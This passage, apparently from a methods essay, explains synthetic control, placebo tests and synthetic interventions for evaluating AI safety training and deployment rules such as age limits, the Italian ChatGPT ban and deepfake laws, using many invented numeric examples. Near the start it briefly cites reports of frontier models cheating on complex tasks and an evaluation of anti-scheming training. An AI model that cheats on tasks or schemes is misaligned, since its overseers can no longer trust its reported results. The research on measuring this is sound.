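An outsider would more likely ask whether a method made a developer's released models better behaved. Progress shared across developers is a serious alternative explanation for any improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A before-and-after study of either company would attribute the whole improvement to that company's method. A synthetic control that included the other company could remove the shared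 part, unless the other company had quietly adopted a similar method.

Apollo Research's later paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, and includes an evaluation of anti-scheming training. The framework could help explain why a trait changed during a run, but a sibling run is a more direct way to find out how much the trait would have changed otherwise.

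### An invented study of ten developers

Suppose an outsider does have the data. One developer has adopted a new safety training method, nine rivals serve as donors, and the outcome is the rate of harmful help in percentage points. The placebo test across units gives these invented results, sorted by ratio:

| Developer | RMSPE before | RMSPE after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 3 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
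| Treated | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Donor 8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Donor 7 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Donor 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Donor 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Donor 6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Donor 9 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Donor 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Donor 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The treated developer ranks second of ten, so the p-value is 2/10, or 0.20. Donor 9 had larger gaps after the event, but its synthetic control already fit poorly before the event.

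Now suppose donor 3 published a technical report before the study began, and the report describes training with the same method from the same quarter. Donor 3 was therefore treated too and doesn't belong in the donor pool. Without it, the treated developer ranks first of nine, so the p-value is 1/9, or 0.11.

This calculation holds the other ratios fixed. In a real study, donor 3 may have had weight in the other synthetic controls, including the treated developer's. The researcher would then have to recompute them all, and the treated developer might no longer rank first.

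Excluding donor 3 because its ratio is 5.5 would be cheating, since a high ratio at an untreated donor is the evidence the placebo test is meant to find. If the method has no effect and each rank is equally likely, the treated developer comes first in 10% of studies and second in another 10%. A researcher who drops the top donor whenever the treated developer comes second will report a first place in 20% of studies, so the reported p-value of 0.11 should be 0.20.

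Checking only donor 3 for evidence of adoption is a less obvious form of the same mistake. An equally thorough check of the other donors might show that donors 5 and 7 had also adopted the method, and excluding all three would give a p-value of 1/7, or 0.14. Someone who hasn't seen the ratios should check all nine donors and decide which to exclude.

With nine donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so no effect, however large, could reach the 5% level in this study. Excluding donor 3 raises that minimum to 1/9. A p-value above 5% is therefore not evidence that the method doesn't work.

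### Pool several adoptions

If donor 3 adopted the method in the same quarter, the researcher can use that developer as a second treated unit instead of discarding it. Ten developers form 45 possible pairs. If the method has no effect and every pair was equally likely to adopt it, the chance that the two adopters have the two highest ratios is 1/45, or 2.2%.

For a proper test, the researcher would repeat the analysis for all 45 pairs, each time leaving both members of the pair out of the donor pools. They would also need to check the direction of the gaps, since the ratio does not reflect it. If harmful help fell at the treated developer and rose at donor 3, the pair would be poor evidence of a benefit.

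The p-value is 0.20, 0.11 or 0.022, depending on how the researcher treats donor 3, so the published plan needs a rule for such donors.

Developers usually adopt a method at different times, so a researcher can run a separate study for each adoption and combine the ranks. Dube and Zipperer do this for minimum wage increases by averaging the treated states' percentile ranks. Suppose three developers adopt the method, and each study compares one of them with nine untreated donors. They rank second, first and third, so their separate p-values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The ranks add to 6. Of the $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible combinations of three ranks, 20 have a sum of 6 or less, so the combined p-value is 0.02.

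That calculation requires the three ranks to be independent. They won't be if the studies use the same nine donors over overlapping months, because one donor's bad release could change all three ranks. The same problem affects the average effect. If each of $M$ estimates has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average error is

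$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

With four adoptions and $\sigma = 3$ points, this is 1.5 points if the errors are unrelated and 2.4 points if their correlation is 0.5. More adoptions would help little in the second case, since the error cannot fall below 2.1 points.

Donor pools also shrink as a training method spreads. A developer that adopts the method three years after its introduction can serve as a donor for those that adopted it in the first year, but only until it adopts the method itself. The last developers to adopt may have no untreated developers left to use as donors.

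Pooling doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share. If every adopter of a safety method released a more capable model at the same time, averaging over a hundred adopters wouldn't separate the effects of the two changes. In *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting*, Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider (2025) used methods inspired by synthetic control on business data with up to hundreds of millions of units. They predicted what each treated unit would have done without the change, averaged the estimated effects and compared the result with six past randomised experiments. First selecting donors with similar characteristics improved the predictions by about 10%. They also dropped donors with strong connections to treated units. Their prediction methods still introduced some bias in reducing noise, and this bias could affect the conclusions until they corrected for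 it.

The pooled estimate averages over developers whose recipes differ. If a method cuts harmful help by 6 points at two developers and raises it by 3 at a third, the average effect is −3 points, which does not match the effect at any of them. The separate estimates should appear next to the average.

### Predict the effect on a developer that hasn't adopted the method

Ordinary synthetic control estimates how an adopter would have done without the method. A developer that is still deciding has the opposite question. Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *Synthetic Interventions*, extend the method to predict a unit's outcome under a treatment it never received, a problem that Abadie had described as open. The procedure has three steps:

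1. Collect scores for all units under the same condition, usually without the treatment.
2. Use those scores to find weights on the units that later received treatment $d$, so that their weighted sum reproduces the target unit.
3. Apply the weights to those units' outcomes under the treatment.

If unit 1 is the target and $\mathcal I^{(d)}$ is the set of units that received treatment $d$, the prediction is

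$$\hat Y^{(d)}_{1t} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal I^{(d)}} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

In an invented example, developer P is deciding whether to adopt a new training method that developers Q and R adopted after the second quarter. In the first two quarters, P's models helped with 24% and then 22% of harmful requests, Q's with 20% and 18%, and R's with 30% and 28%. A weighted average with 0.6 on Q and 0.4 on R matches P's rates in both quarters. With the training method, Q's rate is 10% and R's is 15%, so P's predicted rate with it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12%. If P's actual rate without the training method is now 17%, the predicted effect of adopting it is −5 percentage points.

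Agarwal and colleagues don't require the weights to be non-negative or to sum to one. To guard against overfitting, they keep only the main patterns in the adopters' earlier scores and regress the target's scores on those.

The weights come from data without the treatment, so it isn't obvious that they should still work with it. The justification is a factor model with an extra part for the treatment:

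$$E\big[Y^{(d)}_{jt}\big] = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} u_{t\ell}\, v_{j\ell}\, \lambda_{d\ell}.$$

Here $u$ depends on the period, $v$ on the unit and $\lambda$ on the treatment, and $r$ is the number of factors. Since $v$ is the same whatever the treatment, a mixture of adopters with the target's values of $v$ has the target's expected outcome under every treatment. The method needs four main assumptions:

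| Assumption | How it could fail for AI developers |
|---|---|
| A unit's traits $v$ don't change with the treatment | Adopting the method also leads a developer to reorganise its training |
| A mixture of the adopters can reproduce the target's traits | Only two similar developers have adopted the method |
| The choice of treatment may depend on traits but not on temporary noise | A developer adopts the method after an unluckily bad release |
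| Differences that matter under the treatment already show in the earlier scores | The method affects only one kind of harmful request, and the earlier scores lump all kinds together |

The second and fourth assumptions can fail. For example, suppose P, Q and R all help with 20% of harmful requests, and the method halves how often they help with cyberattacks and changes nothing else. Help with cyberattacks makes up four-fifths of the harmful answers from Q and R, but only one-fifth of those from P. Q and R both fall to 12%, so the predicted rate for P is 12%, but its true rate with the method would be 18%. The adopters' scores can't reveal the error, because no mixture of Q and R resembles P.

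If R's answers had instead been like P's, Q would have fallen to 12% and R to 18%. Agarwal and colleagues' statistical check is designed to detect this kind of new difference between two adopters that used to score the same. Separate scores for cyberattacks and other requests would help in both situations.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data from an online retailer's experiment. The company had divided its customers into 25 groups of about 10,000 and tried four discount levels, including none, in every group. The researchers used each group's results without a discount and with one randomly assigned discount, then predicted the other 50 of the 100 combinations of group and discount. For the median group, the squared error was 98% to 99% lower than if they had used the average of the groups that received the discount.

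A second test gave much less clear results. The researchers grouped 27 countries by how far people had reduced their movements early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then predicted each country's deaths from those of others in its group. The median improvement over a plain average was 80% for moderate reductions, 46% for small ones and 8% for severe ones. They attribute the last figure to the severe-restriction countries all having few deaths, which left little variation to explain. The researchers could also check predictions only for the level of restriction each country actually had. The test therefore couldn't show whether the method predicts well for a country that had chosen a different level from the countries used to predict its deaths, which is the situation of a developer like P.

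The retailer's design would suit a developer with many small models better than a comparison of rivals. A developer with 25 base models and three safety training methods would need 75 training runs to test every combination. With 25 runs, it could instead score every model without safety training, train each with one randomly assigned method, and predict the other 50 results. The scores without safety training needn't come from different periods, so a hundred varied tests could replace a long release history. Running a few of the predicted combinations would show how far off the predictions are.

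*Causal Imputation via Synthetic Interventions* (2020) covers the case where each unit has received several treatments, such as when biologists test many compounds on each type of cell. It adds a version of the method that weights treatments instead of units. A developer could use this version to predict a new safety method's effect on a base model from the effects of other methods on that model.

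The assumption that a unit's traits stay the same is the hardest to defend when a training method is meant to change how a model behaves. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) proposes a less restrictive statistical model, in which a unit's traits can differ with and without the treatment. But the more weakly those two sets of traits are related, the less a developer can learn about how a model responds to the method from the model's scores without it.

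The predictions are also mainly of average outcomes, as *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) points out. P's predicted 12% wouldn't show how much the rate might vary between training runs, or whether the remaining failures would be minor or severe. P would have little reason to trust even the average with only Q and R to learn from, because the theory behind the confidence intervals assumes many adopters, and many scores both with and without the method.

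## Apply the method to a deployment policy

Synthetic control is usually better suited to evaluating a rule about how people use a model than to evaluating a change in training. The rule has a start date, and a company often applies it in only some countries, which leaves the others as donors. The service also produces daily data that mostly reflect what users do, which is what such a rule is meant to change.

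Most difficulties in the published studies arise because a policy's start date is less clear than it looks or because users respond by going elsewhere.

### Countries with and without access

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October, while Australia got the tool only in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* uses the eleven weeks in which access differed. The company confirmed the launch dates.

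The main analysis is difference-in-differences, with Australia as the comparison. Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and raised its reading level by 1.5 school grades. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3), so there is no sign that the longer petitions did better.

A synthetic control built from Australia, India and New Zealand gives results in the same directions. This adds only a little support, because with three donors a placebo test can't give a p-value below 1/4.

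Change.org had also tested the tool on some users from April to September 2023. The study leaves out those months because its authors don't know which users had the tool. This avoids counting partly treated weeks as untreated, but the estimate then depends on the countries' earlier similarity lasting through a six-month gap. The study repeats the analysis with a false launch in October 2022 and a similar gap before it, and finds no significant effects, which is reassuring.

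The study measures the effect of offering the tool. According to the study's classifier, people used the tool for just over half of the petitions they wrote while they had access to it, so the effect on the petitions they used it for is presumably larger.

A country can also lose access, as Italy did at the end of March 2023 when its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the response to the ban with data on 25 EU countries and about three weeks of history. They used generalised synthetic control, which estimates shared factors from the donor countries and then how strongly Italy responds to each, instead of choosing donor weights.

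On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above the estimated counterfactual on Google's 100-point scale. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder to block than the anonymity network's ordinary entry points, rose by about 9%. Many Italians apparently looked for a way around the ban, and some probably found one.

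The paper's best-known result is weaker. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian software developers with Austrian and French ones and report that output fell by about 50% for two working days. That figure covers only the chance of publishing a software release, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. The other three measures showed no clear effect in that group, and none of the four did among developers who listed no organisation. With eight tests, one false positive would not be surprising.

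Italy later lifted the ban, which allows a further check. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban. If an effect appears when a ban starts and disappears when it ends, another event is less likely to have caused it.

### Two events a week apart

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider stopped serving it.

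Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, estimated the combined effect of these events on three other sites, two of which they don't name. Each treated unit is a section of a site where people share or request such images, and the donors are sections of the same site for other sexual content. The data cover 48 weeks, including 23 after the vote. The placebo test ranks sections by the ratio of squared errors after the vote to those before it:

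| Site and section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, AI and fakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

These results are fairly good evidence that activity on the three sites didn't collapse, but much weaker evidence about the law's effect. After MrDeepfakes closed, its users may have moved to these sites, while the law may have deterred other people. If the closure added 900 posts a week to Site A and the law removed 160, the study would find roughly the same increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't isolate the individual effects, although some of their summaries credit the increase to the law alone.

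The timing on Site A also makes the cause less clear, because its activity began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March. British rules required many websites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March, and users may also have been anticipating the American law. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the event date back to 16 March, the average gap barely changed, from 737 to 763 posts, but the error ratio rose from 79 to 635, probably because the weeks in which Site A had already diverged no longer counted as pre-event. So whatever caused the increase probably started before the House voted.

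4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its sections were recovering from the outage, perhaps at different speeds, when the event began. The paper also marks 4chan's p-value of 0.100 as significant because it is the lowest possible with ten units, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger.

At least one other event happened around the same time. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then organised to archive more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to another site, Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

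I would worry most about the donors. AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would have raised posting in the AI sections much more than in the others even without the law. Site B had also only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, so some of the increase may come from users changing how they tag posts. Sections for AI images of invented people would be better donors, because they would be affected by the same improvements in AI tools but not targeted by the law.

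### An age limit in one country

Suppose a company bars under-16s in one country from open-ended chats with AI companions, starting on 1 March. That country is the treated unit, and the donors are countries where the service has no such limit. The evaluator should leave out donors that introduce their own age rules during the study and look for donors with similar school holidays, since holidays probably affect teenagers' use.

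A policy may not take effect on its official start date. The companion service Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for underage users on 25 November 2025, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users can easily sign up with a false age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found that chatbots could estimate users' ages but took no action when they identified children, contrary to their own policies. An evaluator should therefore use test accounts in each country to check when the limit takes effect.

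In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used synthetic control methods to study Google searches in American states that passed laws requiring pornography sites to check ages. According to their preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), searches for Pornhub, which complied or withdrew, generally fell sharply when a law took effect. In Louisiana, that was more than six months after the law passed. In Texas, a court challenge delayed the law, and searches fell only after Pornhub left the state.

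If the company announces the limit in January, some teenagers may leave the AI companion or change their stated age before the limit takes effect in March. The evaluator should choose the weights with data from before the announcement and report the gap for January to March separately.

### Users who move or hide

Lang and colleagues found that searches for Pornhub fell by 51% in the three months after the laws took effect. Over the same period, searches for XVideos, which didn't comply, rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Before the laws, the synthetic controls closely matched actual searches, with average errors of 0.7 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. But Google scales each search term separately, so the 51% and 48% changes don't show whether total use fell, though Lang and colleagues think it probably did.

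The same responses could make the invented age limit look far more effective than it is. Suppose the country has a million residents under 16, of whom 200,000 use the service and have 1,000 harmful conversations a week. After the limit, they respond in four ways:

| Response | Under-16s | Weekly harmful conversations per 1,000 | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false age | 60,000 | 5 | 300 |
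| Hide their location | 20,000 | 5 | 100 |
| Move to a less careful service | 50,000 | 12 | 600 |
| Stop using companions | 70,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is still 1,000. But if the company estimates ages from behaviour, it sees only 300 in this country, a fall of 70%. If it counts only accounts registered to under-16s, it sees none.

The users who hide their location also contaminate the donors. Suppose they all appear to be in a neighbouring country of the same size, which makes up half of the synthetic control. The neighbour's count rises from 1,000 to 1,100, which raises the synthetic control to 1,050. The estimated effect is then −750 a week, although the true effect on harmful conversations is zero.

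Dividing by the number of users would cause a different error. The users who remain may be the most determined or the most vulnerable, so their average could get worse even if the limit helped everyone who left. A better measure is the number of harmful conversations per million under-16s in the country, including conversations on rival services where possible.

A rule can affect services it doesn't legally cover. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) uses adult-content forums on Reddit as a comparison group and concludes that state age-check laws don't invalidate this choice, partly because the laws don't apply to Reddit. But people could move to Reddit to avoid age checks on other sites.

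The checklist for synthetic control studies in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) includes placebo tests on groups that a policy doesn't apply to. Adults in the same country may be an unreliable group for this test, because age checks can drive them away even though the limit doesn't apply to them. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) stopped using a companion service after it asked for a face check, out of fear of hacking or identification. A fall in adult use could therefore be a side effect of the limit rather than a sign of a poor synthetic control.

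The study also has to last long enough for its outcome to change. A Stanford evaluation of Australia's social media ban for under-16s lasts two years, and one of its advisers, quoted in the internet and health research journal JMIR, considers a significant effect on young people's mental health very unlikely in that time. Exposure to harmful conversations should change sooner than mental health.

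### Reports that rise when harm falls

A company that introduces an age limit may add a simpler way to report harmful conversations at the same time. Suppose harmful conversations fall from 1,000 to 600 a week, but the share that users report rises from 2% to 5%, so reports rise from 20 to 30. A synthetic control doesn't correct for the change in reporting, because the donor countries don't have the new tool.

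Conversely, reports can fall when a company makes reporting less prominent. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a new warning that Google shows to people who search for such material. The old version mostly directed them to reporting hotlines, while the new one stresses the consequences and puts offers of therapeutic help first. A fall in hotline reports after this change could mean only that fewer people saw the hotline links.

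Umbach and colleagues instead measured further searches for such material in the same session, which fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the old warning. This outcome doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, but it counts a person who continues on another search engine as deterred.

For the age limit, the company could grade a random sample of conversations from every country, using the same grader throughout. It could also introduce the reporting tool everywhere several months before the limit.

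### Choose where the rollout starts

A company that controls the rollout can make the later analysis much easier. In *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, Abadie and Jinglong Zhao propose choosing the treated regions and the comparison regions together. Let $X_j$ be region $j$'s earlier outcomes and other predictors, and $\bar X$ their average over all regions. The company chooses weights $s_j$ for the regions that get the rule first and $w_j$ for the comparison regions to minimise

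$$\Big\|\bar X-\sum_j s_jX_j\Big\|^2+\Big\|\bar X-\sum_j w_jX_j\Big\|^2.$$

The double bars measure distance across all the predictors. The weights in each set are non-negative and sum to one, no region can be in both groups, and the company can cap the number of treated regions. Both groups should then resemble the whole market, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the rule's average effect across the market.

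Take five invented regions of equal size, with these rates of harmful conversations per 10,000:

| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 |
| B | 30 | 24 |
| C | 24 | 24 |
| D | 38 | 38 |
| E | 28 | 26 |

If the company can start in only one region, it should choose E. E's rates equal the average of all five regions, and equal weights on the other four reproduce them exactly. D, where the problem is worst, is less suitable because its closest match is E alone, which leaves gaps of 10 and 12 points before the rule begins. With real data, the company would want far more than two months of history.

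The company can make a placebo test across regions valid by choosing at random which regions get the policy, from among those that are about equally suitable. If it chooses two of eight, there are 28 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/28, or about 3.6%.

The company also needs to leave some regions unchanged long enough to serve as a comparison. Google introduced its new warning in eleven regions on 12 February 2025 and made smaller changes in the other ten on 24 February. Umbach and colleagues couldn't evaluate the smaller changes because they had no suitable comparison group. During the study, the company should avoid upgrading the model or changing its filters in only some regions. If an upgrade can't wait, releasing it everywhere on the same day is better, although regions may still respond differently.

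### Data for an outside evaluator

Public data are rarely enough. Google's search figures, for example, can't be split by age, so Lang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the age-check laws changed what minors did. An outside evaluator of the invented age limit would need several things from the company:

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Daily counts for every country, from at least a year before the announcement | Choosing weights and allowing for holidays |
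| Counts by estimated age as well as stated age | Finding under-16s who give a false age |
| Graded random samples of conversations | Measuring harm without relying on reports |
| Dates of all changes to models, filters, age checks and reporting tools, by country | Finding other events |
| Billing country alongside connection location | Estimating how many paying users hide their location |

The company can supply most of this as weekly totals, without giving the evaluator anyone's conversations. The totals should include accounts that users later closed, or the history will omit the people who left because of the limit.

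Even complete records from one company won't show what happens on other services, but a survey can help. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, taken in March and April 2026 after the country's social media ban began, that also included a sample of American teenagers. For a synthetic control study, the evaluator would have to start the surveys well before the age limit takes effect and repeat them in every donor country.
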